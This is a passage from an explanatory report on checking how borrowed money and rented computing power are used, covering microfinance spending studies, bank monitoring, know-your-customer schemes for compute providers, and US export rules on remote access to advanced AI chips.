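Borrowers admitted the least to the bank and the most when nobody could identify their answers. The figures from surveyors' interviews are lower in the second study, perhaps partly because it counted anyone who did not mention having a loan as answering no.

The surveyors also visited the rejected applicants. Without mentioning loans, they asked people in both groups to list every payment of 1,000 pesos or more in the previous two weeks. The same share of each group, 13.3 per cent, had made a household purchase of at least 5,000 pesos. If the loans had paid for such purchases, the share should have been higher in the approved group. The approved group was slightly more likely to have repaid other debts (14.2 per cent against 12.6), but chance could easily explain the difference.

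The approved group spent more on its businesses. Its members spent about 5,000 to 5,700 pesos more in total than the rejected group, depending on how the researchers treated unusually large values. This difference understates the effect of a loan, because some approved applicants never took one and some rejected applicants got one anyway. Approval raised the chance of having a loan from these banks by only 33 percentage points. After adjusting for this, Karlan and colleagues estimated that each loan led to about 15,000 to 16,000 pesos of extra spending, close to the average loan of 14,600 pesos. Almost all of the extra spending was on business stock.

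About one borrower in nine reported, through the list method, spending a large part of the loan on the household, yet the loans did not measurably increase large household purchases. Both findings can be true. Suppose a shopkeeper has 10,000 pesos, a leaking roof and empty shelves. Without a loan, she would repair the roof and leave the shelves empty. If she borrows another 10,000 pesos, she might pay the roofer with the loan and buy stock with her own money. She could then truthfully say that she spent the loan on the roof, but she would have repaired it anyway, so the loan's effect was to fill the shelves.

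The opposite error can also occur. Suppose the same shopkeeper would have bought the stock without the loan and left the roof alone. With the loan, she could pay her supplier from the borrowed money and the roofer from the till. Her invoices would satisfy any bank, but the loan would have led to a repaired roof rather than the business expansion the lender wanted. This is substitution, as in the rented-chip example.

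Lenders can trace the cash to learn whether a borrower kept to the terms, and compare borrowers with a control group to learn what changed because of the loan. A compute provider that inspects its own machines is like a lender tracing cash, because it learns only whether customers kept to the terms. It could catch a customer who broke the terms but would otherwise have done the same forbidden work on its own chips. It could also miss a customer who kept to the terms but tripled its forbidden work because the rental freed up its own chips.

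The estimate that about 100 per cent of the spending went on stock is uncertain because the two-week comparison had only 143 rejected applicants. In the version that capped the largest values, the 95 per cent range for additional spending on stock was roughly 1,400 to 9,300 pesos per approved applicant, while spending the whole loan on stock would have meant about 4,800. The household result is firmer, since an increase of more than about 800 pesos was unlikely in the same version. The fuller analysis found no clear increase in household spending or debt repayment among approved applicants, although an earlier manuscript by Karlan and Zinman had mentioned increases in both.

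The result may also be specific to these loans. Their high interest rates and weekly repayments gave borrowers good reason to buy goods they could resell quickly. Karlan and colleagues were surprised by the result, because an earlier study with one of the same banks had found that borderline borrowers reduced their business investment.

### How often banks check

In *Bank monitoring*, Gustafson, Ivanov and Meisenzahl (2021) studied syndicated loans, which several lenders make together to one borrower. Banks typically asked for information at least monthly, but they actively monitored only about 20 per cent of loans, through site visits or independent appraisals of assets. The lead bank monitored more when it had more to gain from doing so, and banks monitored more after a borrower's finances worsened.

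Inspections affect later payments. In *Bank Monitoring with On-Site Inspections*, Heitz, Martin and Ufier (2023) examined nearly 30,000 construction loans that banks had paid out in instalments. Banks refused more payment requests from borrowers with negative inspection reports, according to the published version (2026). Banks also inspected more when the local economy declined or when their own finances were unstable. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, monitoring reduced the risk of default.

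In both studies, banks monitored borrowers more closely when they were more worried about repayment. Neither study suggests that banks did so because the forbidden purpose was more harmful to other people. Banks may also do little about a breach they know of. *Benign Neglect of Covenant Violations* found that banks with more capital intervened less when borrowers broke the conditions of their loans, and that these borrowers tended to perform better afterwards, so overlooking a breach can make sense for the bank.

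Lenders also have reasons to monitor borrowers beyond a direct financial stake. Sheila Jiang and colleagues studied banks that had sold most of their share in a loan to investors (University of Florida, 2024). These banks had little left to lose if the borrower defaulted, but they still monitored the borrower closely.

### How compute providers' position differs

Lenders usually bear part of the loss when a borrower misuses a loan. If a company borrows to build a factory and gambles the money on shares, it may be unable to repay. A compute provider is paid the same whether a customer runs a fraud operation or forecasts the weather, so it may lose nothing unless victims sue, a regulator intervenes or other networks block its addresses. The provider also has less reason to investigate a customer who pays promptly, whereas a missed payment gives an Indian bank both a reason and a duty to look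 for wilful default.

Regulation U is a closer precedent for compute than ordinary lending because its cap protects the stock market, and a bank with enough collateral may not mind what its customer buys. The Federal Reserve therefore requires a signed statement and obliges the bank to investigate warning signs. A companion rule, Regulation X, makes borrowers liable if they wilfully break the limits. A similar law for compute would give providers a reason to question a customer's declaration, though they would still need something to check it against.

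Compute providers have much better control over their resource than lenders do. A loan leaves the bank when the borrower receives it, but rented chips stay in the provider's building, where the provider meters them continuously and can withdraw them mid-job. Renting is rather like a construction loan paid in hourly instalments. The difficulty is knowing when to cut off access, because a meter reading may show only that the chips were busy, whereas a building inspector can see whether a wall has been built.

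Withdrawing compute also achieves less than recalling a loan. A lender can demand repayment of money the borrower has already misspent, and can seize collateral if the borrower does not pay. A provider can stop supplying compute, but it cannot take back the computing already done. A customer who has already trained a forbidden model and downloaded it still has the model after losing the account.

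Lenders can trace how a loan is spent because the borrower usually pays someone else who also keeps records. A bank can compare the borrower's invoice with the supplier's delivery note and its own transfer. A training run on rented chips involves no such third party who could confirm what it was for. To get a similar safeguard, the compute provider would have to run the permitted job itself or supply compute in a form suited only to that job.

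Providers could more easily copy India's rules on where the money went. A contract could forbid customers to pass capacity to affiliates without approval, and require them to account for all the chip-hours they use. A customer who rented 400 chips for a month and could document work for only 300 would be in breach, even if nobody could establish what the other 100 were used for. But these terms would cover only the rented chips. Banks can ask to see a borrower's whole balance sheet and its accounts elsewhere, which gives them at least some chance of noticing substitution.

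Shared records also strengthen a lender's penalties. An Indian company that one bank lists as a wilful defaulter cannot simply borrow from another bank. Compute providers have no equivalent record, so a customer that one provider bans can apply to another. But providers can act much faster than banks. Google Cloud gives customers 24 hours to correct a violation, while an Indian borrower has 21 days just to answer the first notice. If providers began to share lists of banned customers, a mistaken ban would do far more damage, and customers would have a stronger claim to the kind of hearing that Indian borrowers receive.

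## Checking who the customer is and who stands behind it

A ban works only if the provider recognises the banned customer when it applies again under another company's name. Banks have the same problem with money launderers, so many countries require them to perform know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it says it will do. Some AI developers now make similar checks, and US officials have tried to require them of cloud companies. KYC suits restrictions on the end user, such as sanctions, but is much less useful for restrictions on the end use, because a customer with genuine documents can still lie about its plans.

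### The steps of a check

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts banks' know-your-customer procedure to companies that rent out chips. Suppose a firm registered in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 chips for 90 days to train a weather model. The provider first checks that the firm exists. It asks for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of the directors and senior managers, then compares the answers with government registers.

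The provider then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the firm. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the firm or exercises "substantial control" over it. If a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns the Singapore firm, the provider has to find out who owns the holding company, and so on until it reaches actual people. If five partners each owned 20 per cent, none would meet the ownership threshold, and the provider would have to work out which of them runs the firm, which is hard to tell from a share register.

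The provider then compares the names with official lists, such as the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people and firms and the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain US technology without a licence. Egan and Heim propose that providers collect each owner's date of birth, nationality and identity number, which help distinguish a sanctioned person from someone with the same name.

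The customer also says in general terms what the compute is for and whether it will sublet any of it. The provider considers this along with the other information it has to rate the customer's risk. Egan and Heim's warning signs include unclear funding, directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, large data transfers to or from such a country, and a request for much more compute than leading models need. A bank must investigate further before accepting a customer it rates as high-risk. Egan and Heim would also require compute providers to report to the government any customer that matches a risk profile the government has defined.

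The provider repeats parts of the check after the account opens, because owners change and projects grow. It might notice that the weather firm has doubled its order, or that a customer who said it would only run a finished model is using its chips in a way typical of training. It also keeps records of which customers it accepted and refused, so that investigators can consult them.

### A threshold for the largest customers

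Most customers rent too little compute to train a powerful model, so Egan and Heim would apply the full procedure only above a compute threshold. The scheme would cover providers with enough advanced chips to take a customer past that threshold, mainly large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google, AWS and Oracle. They suggest it might later also cover companies that train models on their own chips.

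Egan and Heim define the threshold as a total number of calculations, and suggest starting at the amount used to train models like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and trained for an estimated $50 million. The government would lower the threshold if better algorithms let developers get the same results with less compute, and could raise it if society became better at managing the risks. They expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use 8 to 64 times as much compute as those of late 2023, and an unchanged threshold would cover far more than the handful of models they had in mind.

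Providers can track a customer's total calculations without reading its code or data. They multiply the chip-hours they already count for billing by the chip's speed. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ calculations and each of the weather firm's 2,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Together they can perform about 1.7 × 10²³ a day, so the firm would reach half the threshold after 29 days, 80 per cent after 46 and the full threshold after 58. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50 and 80 per cent. If the customer reached the threshold without completing the KYC check, the provider would cut it off.

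The provider would probably know much sooner. Customers usually have to negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, and the provider could calculate from the weather firm's 90-day order, before any chips started running, that it would exceed the threshold. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

But the count overstates the size of the model. Chips rarely run at full speed, and Egan and Heim note that developers may use two to four times as much compute in total as the final training run needs, because they also run experiments. The count also includes inference, so a company with a popular chatbot could pass the threshold without training anything. Egan and Heim deliberately leave open how a scheme should treat large-scale inference. The total is therefore a good way to decide which customers to question,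 but the provider needs other evidence to find out what those customers are doing.

### The proposed US rule

The US government's plan for checking cloud customers began as a response to hacking. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers to obtain a domestic internet address, and the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks in the SolarWinds attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

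The effort stalled early in the Biden administration after the industry objected, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). President Biden revived and extended it in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which added duties for foreign resellers and required reports on large AI training runs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then proposed a rule combining the two orders, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

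The proposal would have required every US provider of rented computing infrastructure to have a written customer identification programme, regardless of the amount of compute involved. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses used to manage the account. They would also have had to verify the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners, using documents or other methods of the provider's choice. Providers could have skipped verification if the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, but would still have had to make reasonable efforts to confirm that they were.

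Under the proposal, each provider would also have had to decide in advance when to refuse a customer it could not verify, when to allow limited or closely monitored use while it kept trying, and when to close the account. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. In an annual certification, it would have told BIS how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer and what it did in each case.

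Foreign resellers, which buy American cloud services and sell them on, would have needed similar programmes. US providers would have had to make sure of this and give BIS a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If a provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer whose transaction could result in a large model with capabilities useful for hacking. BIS left the technical definition of such a model to later guidance, which could include a compute threshold. According to Allison and Triolo, the reports would have covered the expected amount of compute, the start and completion dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. Deliberately avoiding the facts would not have excused a provider, because BIS defined knowledge to include awareness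 of a high probability, and officials could infer that awareness from the avoidance.

There is no sign that BIS issued a final rule by the end of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, a tracker entry, lists nothing after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports and reseller duties. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the basic requirement to identify foreign customers could return. BIS has also approached the subject through export law, with a rule in November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips.

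### What model developers require

Some model developers have introduced their own checks. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring identity verification from organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through its API. Someone at the organisation has to submit a government-issued identity document from a supported country. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for one person to open many verified accounts. The check identifies a person who acts for the organisation, but not necessarily its owners. OpenAI has stricter requirements for people who want special access for security work.

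Anthropic already refused to sell in China and certain other places, but companies based there were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore excluded organisations controlled by companies from those places, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any organisation that such companies own more than 50 per cent of, directly or indirectly. Anthropic argued that companies under Chinese control may have to share data or cooperate with Chinese intelligence services.

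An ownership rule of this kind can exclude customers that a search for beneficial owners would not flag. If a Chinese company with thousands of small shareholders owns 60 per cent of the Singapore weather firm, there may be no individual with a 25 per cent stake. A provider could verify the firm's local director, confirm its address and find nobody on a sanctions list. Under Anthropic's rule, the parent company's 60 per cent stake is enough to exclude the firm. The rule also excludes Chinese-owned businesses with harmless uses, such as translating menus, but it means Anthropic does not have to judge each business's intentions.

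The rule still depends on Anthropic discovering who owns the customer. A parent company can hold its stake through a shell company, which has no real business and exists mainly to own things or hide who owns them. Anyone who can set up a shell company without showing identification can give it a clean set of corporate documents.

### How well identity checks work

*Global Shell Games* reports an experiment in which the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easy it is to set up an untraceable company. Posing as consultants who wanted one, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that form companies for clients, in 182 countries. International standards require such firms to collect proof of identity. In 48 per cent of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any identity documents.

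The researchers also varied the emails at random to see what influenced the answers. Obvious signs of crime often had little effect. Reminding firms of the rules made them no more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties, and offering extra money to ignore the rules made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, perhaps because regulators had put the havens under more pressure.

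The percentages count only replies. Many firms never answered, and some of those may have been turning down a suspicious client. Other firms might have asked for documents later. But a customer who wants a shell company needs only one careless firm, and can keep sending emails until it finds one. If a cloud company later checks the shell's certificate of incorporation, the certificate may be genuine but contain no information about the owner.

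Banks have much more to lose than firms that form companies, but they too broke rules that nobody enforced. Egan and Heim recount that few banks complied with the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, when US regulators did not enforce them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. It also led more customers to evade reporting by splitting large cash transactions to stay under the threshold of $10,000 a day, a practice known as structuring that is now a crime. This suggests that penalties affect compliance more than the wording of the rules does, which fits the experiment's finding that reminders alone did nothing.

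Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which US rules barred from export to China. The university obtained the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. Reuters had examined more than 50 public procurement documents and found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted US technology or access to it through cloud services.

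The arrangement was apparently legal, because US rules at the time restricted exporting the chips but not using them remotely. It is therefore weak evidence that AWS failed to meet an obligation. But it shows how an intermediary can separate the provider from the end user. If AWS's customer was Yunda, AWS could have checked Yunda correctly and still not learned about the university.

Journalists found the university because Chinese public institutions publish their purchases. A private company that rented the same chips would have left no such record, so the 11 organisations are probably a poor guide to the total. The purchase was also small. Even at $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys only 14,000 chip-hours, about half a per cent of what the weather firm would need to reach the threshold in the earlier example. Egan and Heim's scheme would not have covered it, which they would probably accept,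 since they consider small amounts of compute of little strategic concern.

### Ways around the check

Resellers are hard to control because providers rely on them to check customers, yet they earn money from each sale. The proposed US rule tried to correct this by requiring providers to drop resellers that did not check their customers. The November 2026 export rule may also force suppliers to ask about their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). But each additional intermediary between the provider and the end user is another party that may fail to ask.

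Subsidiaries and shell companies can be easier to trace if governments keep registers of beneficial owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement to report beneficial owners, which took effect in January 2024, would help. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider that wants to know who owns a Delaware company again has to rely mainly on what the company tells it.

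The initial check can't catch a stolen account, because the person the provider verified is no longer the one using it. To notice the theft, the provider has to compare later activity with what it knows about the real customer. For this reason, BIS's proposal would have required providers to record the IP address, date and time of each administrative login. Model developers also face fraudulent accounts, which people have used in large numbers to copy models.

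Customers can also split their use among providers so that no single provider sees enough to trigger a full check. The equivalent in banking is structuring, where a customer splits cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. A large training run is harder to split than a cash deposit because the chips need fast links, but smaller experiments and inference are much easier to divide. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about these customers, although US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. They suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. This would miss a customer who used a different shell company for each account, unless the providers had traced the shell companies to the same owner.

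A customer may misuse the compute even if it is who it claims to be. A reputable university can train a model for an army, and a bank employee can use the bank's account for fraud. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's stated plans are difficult to verify. They suggest looking at how the customer wants its chips linked and how many hours it uses, since these tend to differ between training and inference. These patterns could reveal that a weather firm was running a model instead of training one, but not whether the model predicted storms or selected military targets.

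KYC also does little about substitution. Egan and Heim's list covers the customer's identity and its use of the rented compute, but not the chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere. A provider could ask about those chips, but the answer would be another unverified statement from the customer.

### Privacy and cost

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about how the proposed rule would affect companies and internet users who value the privacy and security of their data. The rule would have applied to any foreigner who rented a small server to run a website, and even to free trials. A foreign dissident might have good reason not to want an American company to keep a record of their name, payment details and the IP addresses they log in from.

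BIS tried to limit the intrusion by dropping the idea of collecting national identity numbers. It also would have required providers to protect the records and give access only to employees who needed it. These safeguards would have reduced the risk of leaks, but they would not have satisfied people who object to government access, because one stated aim of the rule was to make records available to law enforcement.

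The American plans also worried foreign governments. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could strengthen US dominance. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could report large training runs to their own governments, and US cloud companies would only confirm that they had done so. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the customer identification requirement but urged BIS to delay the monitoring of AI models until allies adopted similar rules. Without such rules abroad, customers who wanted privacy could move to foreign providers, where US officials would see less than before.

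BIS estimated that its rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low figure is based on 25 affected providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though BIS thought the rule would not affect most of them. BIS expected each identity check to take about 20 minutes, which seems optimistic for a company with several layers of foreign owners. For comparison, Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, though that covers far more than identity checks.

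*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Others had told BIS in an earlier consultation that skilled hackers would evade identity checks. This objection is strongest for small accounts, which a hacker can replace within hours. It is weaker for a customer who needs thousands of linked chips for months, because few providers can supply them and the customer has to negotiate with a sales team.

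The cost objection is also weaker for large customers. If an investigation cost $50,000, it would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $50 million training run. Egan and Heim therefore suggest light checks for all cloud customers and thorough checks for those above the threshold. This would put most of the expense where providers can afford it, but a purchase like Shenzhen University's would get only the light check.

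## United States export rules on rented computing power

US export law controlled where chips went but not who used them over the internet, so Shenzhen University could rent chips that it could not legally import. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule to close that gap. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If the data centre's operator will not reveal its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of such rentals.

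### From exported chips to rented ones

The Export Administration Regulations cover the movement of goods, software and technology. In 2009 BIS advised that "providing computational capacity" fell outside them, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Cloud companies came to rely on this widely cited advice, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

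The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions by requiring sellers to have a licence to ship such chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. A Chinese company could no longer have its Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips. But the rule did not expressly mention a Malaysian data centre that bought the chips and rented them to the Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. Many of the new data centres there served Chinese customers, and some chips were probably smuggled into China.

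In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and issued narrower guidance instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that training AI models for companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo could trigger existing controls on military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS treated supplying a data centre for such training as a red flag, a warning sign that the seller has to investigate. BIS threatened to put foreign companies that trained these models on its Entity List, even if they had broken no rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based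 Enforcement* (2025).

This guidance was hard to apply because a data centre could rarely know whether an intelligence agency would use a Chinese customer's model.

In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider exports of H200-class chips to China case by case, with conditions on remote access. The text in the Federal Register (2026) requires the Chinese recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. It also requires a testing laboratory to examine every shipment before it leaves the United States, and it limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American users. BIS can check the laboratory report and the shipment totals itself, but it depends on the Chinese buyer to screen remote users after the chips have arrived.

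By June 2026 BIS had also reminded sellers that Chinese-headquartered companies needed licences for advanced chips wherever they were located. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had "until further notice", as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports, but that notice came five months later.

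### What the new rule requires

The November rule added section 744.24 to the regulations. Under this section, a person needs a licence to export an advanced chip, re-export it between foreign countries, or transfer it within a foreign country if they know it is destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to or for restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran.

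The requirement applies to data centres in allied countries and to foreign data centres that American companies run. It also covers servers that contain the chips. Export law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but a seller who knows of the forbidden use cannot rely on that exemption.

BIS will review applications under the new section case by case. It still presumes it will refuse direct sales to restricted companies, except for some less powerful chips for China and Macau, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that wants 2,000 advanced chips may therefore have a better chance of using them legally if a foreign data centre buys them and gets a licence to rent them out. This makes some sense because a data centre can cut off a tenant, while a seller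 cannot take back chips it has sold.

### Twelve million TPP in hardware

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can perform each second, measured in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group. A group of 757 H100s has an aggregate TPP of 11,984,824, just under the threshold, and one more chip raises it to 12,000,656, just over it.

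National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Most units without crossing the threshold | Units that cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 573 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 222 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 4 | 5 |
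| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 3 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The two limits are not quite comparable, because the AI Diffusion Rule counted chips shipped to a customer, while the new threshold counts the computing power that restricted companies can use.

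Aggregate TPP measures how fast a group of chips can calculate, not how many calculations it performs. At $2 per chip-hour, a Chinese company could rent 757 H100s for a year for about $13 million without crossing the threshold. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, as in the earlier example of the weather firm, they would pass 10²⁵ calculations after 153 days. Egan and Heim's proposed scheme would flag this customer because it counts total calculations.

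The opposite can happen with a short, intense job. Shenzhen University's roughly 14,000 chip-hours would keep six or seven chips busy for 90 days, but the university could have rented 758 H100s for about 18 hours instead. Read literally, the threshold covers only the second arrangement, although both provide the same amount of computing.

### Linked sites and customers' customers

BIS counts computing power across "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The link can be digital. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings. If it gives a Chinese company 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo, and moves the company's jobs between them, the company has access to 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP.

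According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not clearly settle whether an operator that rents 400 chips to each of two unrelated Chinese companies must count their chips together. The threshold also appears not to cover a customer that rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators. No operator would provide more than 12 million TPP, but the customer would have 2,100 chips. It could not easily combine them for one large training run, but it could use them for smaller jobs.

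According to the same analysis, BIS also applies the rule to computing power that a data centre provides to an unrestricted customer if that customer is training models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or merely providing models to one. BIS calls these "Super Intelligence" models, but the term covers what most people call AI.

Suppose a Japanese developer rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka and uses all of them to train a model for a Chinese bank. The data centre is providing computing power for the bank, even though the two have no contract. The case is harder if the developer uses the chips to run a model for 5,000 business customers and the Chinese bank is one of them. The developer is providing a model to a restricted company, but it is unclear whether the data centre should count all 1,000 chips or only the small share used to answer the bank's requests.

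### When the customers change

When a seller ships chips, it may have no reason to expect that the buyer will rent them to Chinese customers. A data centre in Finland could buy 2,000 H100s to serve European companies and rent half of them to a Chinese company a year later. The chips would stay in Finland, so the rental would not be an export.

BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence. Whoever has the chips at the time must obtain the licence, even if they played no part in importing them. A seller that ships chips without a licence must therefore warn the buyer in writing that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's approval, and that the buyer must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises sellers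 to consider whether their procedures can detect such changes after delivery.

The warning makes it harder for a data centre operator to claim ignorance, but BIS and the seller will not learn from it that the customers have changed. The operator is best placed to notice the change, but it earns rent from the customers and so has a financial reason not to report it.

BIS can also notify a particular company, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for specified items or destinations. BIS then does not have to prove that the company already knew about a risk. But BIS first needs its own evidence about which companies should receive a letter.

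### Presumed knowledge

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows. As in the 2024 proposal, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, but a seller that asks few questions may never become suspicious.

Under BIS's note to section 744.24, a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The information must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The seller can still proceed without a licence if it resolves the red flag before the transaction.

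Suppose a data centre in Poland orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker and explains that its biggest customer is a reseller that refuses to identify its own clients. If the server maker shipped the chips without asking further, it could not defend itself by saying it had no evidence of Chinese users. It would have to get an answer from the reseller, apply for a licence or turn down the order.

The new rule gives both data centres and chip sellers a reason to establish who the users are. In an ordinary rental, a provider that does not check loses nothing and keeps the customer. Under the rule, a data centre that cannot account for its customers may be unable to buy more chips, and a seller that ignores the problem risks a penalty. The duty is also stronger than a bank's under Regulation U, because missing information is enough to require an investigation, even without warning signs.

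The presumption works less well against a Chinese company that rents chips through a shell company. If the data centre checked the shell's documents and the seller had no other cause for doubt, both could defend their conduct to BIS. The rule also makes the seller rely on checks by a data centre that earns money from the customer, a weakness it shares with the 2024 proposal on foreign resellers.

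The questions about ownership go further than the licence test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the note extends the inquiry from ownership to control. BIS wants to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to escape the rule. If a Chinese company sold 60 per cent of its Singapore subsidiary to a friendly investor but kept the power to appoint its directors, a simple check of shareholdings might miss the connection.

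### Licences by destination

The same rule goes beyond these checks for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sending advanced chips there requires a licence, whatever the chips are for, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Holland & Knight also describes a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved organisations.

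Where a product is shipped is much easier to establish than how it is used, but requiring a licence for every shipment also burdens buyers with no Chinese customers. In the original five countries, BIS exempts recipients from the licence requirement if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The seller must instead report each transaction by the start of the following month, identifying the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, the quantity and the TPP.

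Such reports show where the chips went and who was supposed to use them, but not what happened later. Malaysia may provide a second source. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. An investigator could compare an American seller's shipments with the Malaysian import records. If a data centre had supposedly installed 5,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 1,000, the investigator would have reason to ask about the other 4,000.

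### The exclusion for recommender systems

BIS made an exception for computing power that restricted companies use only for "commercial recommender systems". These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as when an online shop chooses which shoes to show a customer. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. The exception does not cover anything that generates new text, images, audio, video or software.

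The exception makes an otherwise simple restriction on the user also depend on how the chips are used. A data centre can establish that its tenant is Chinese and count the chips, but it now also has to know whether the tenant is using them to recommend products or to train a language model, and the same H100s can do both. A customer's use can also change. A shop that used the chips only to rank products would no longer qualify for the exception if it started using them to write product descriptions.

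To use the exception, the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it performed. BIS can compare later evidence with the report, but most of the report's contents come from companies that benefit from the exception. Independently checking what the computing power is used for would require workload classification, and even that might only show what was running at the time of the check.

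A further problem is substitution, where a company rents chips for one task to free its own for another. Suppose a Chinese video company owns 5,000 chips in China and uses 3,000 to recommend videos and 2,000 to train a language model. It rents 3,000 H100s in Japan, almost four times the threshold, and moves the recommendations there. It then uses all 5,000 of its own chips to train the language model, two and a half times as many as before, even though the Japanese data centre runs only a recommender system and the report to BIS is accurate.

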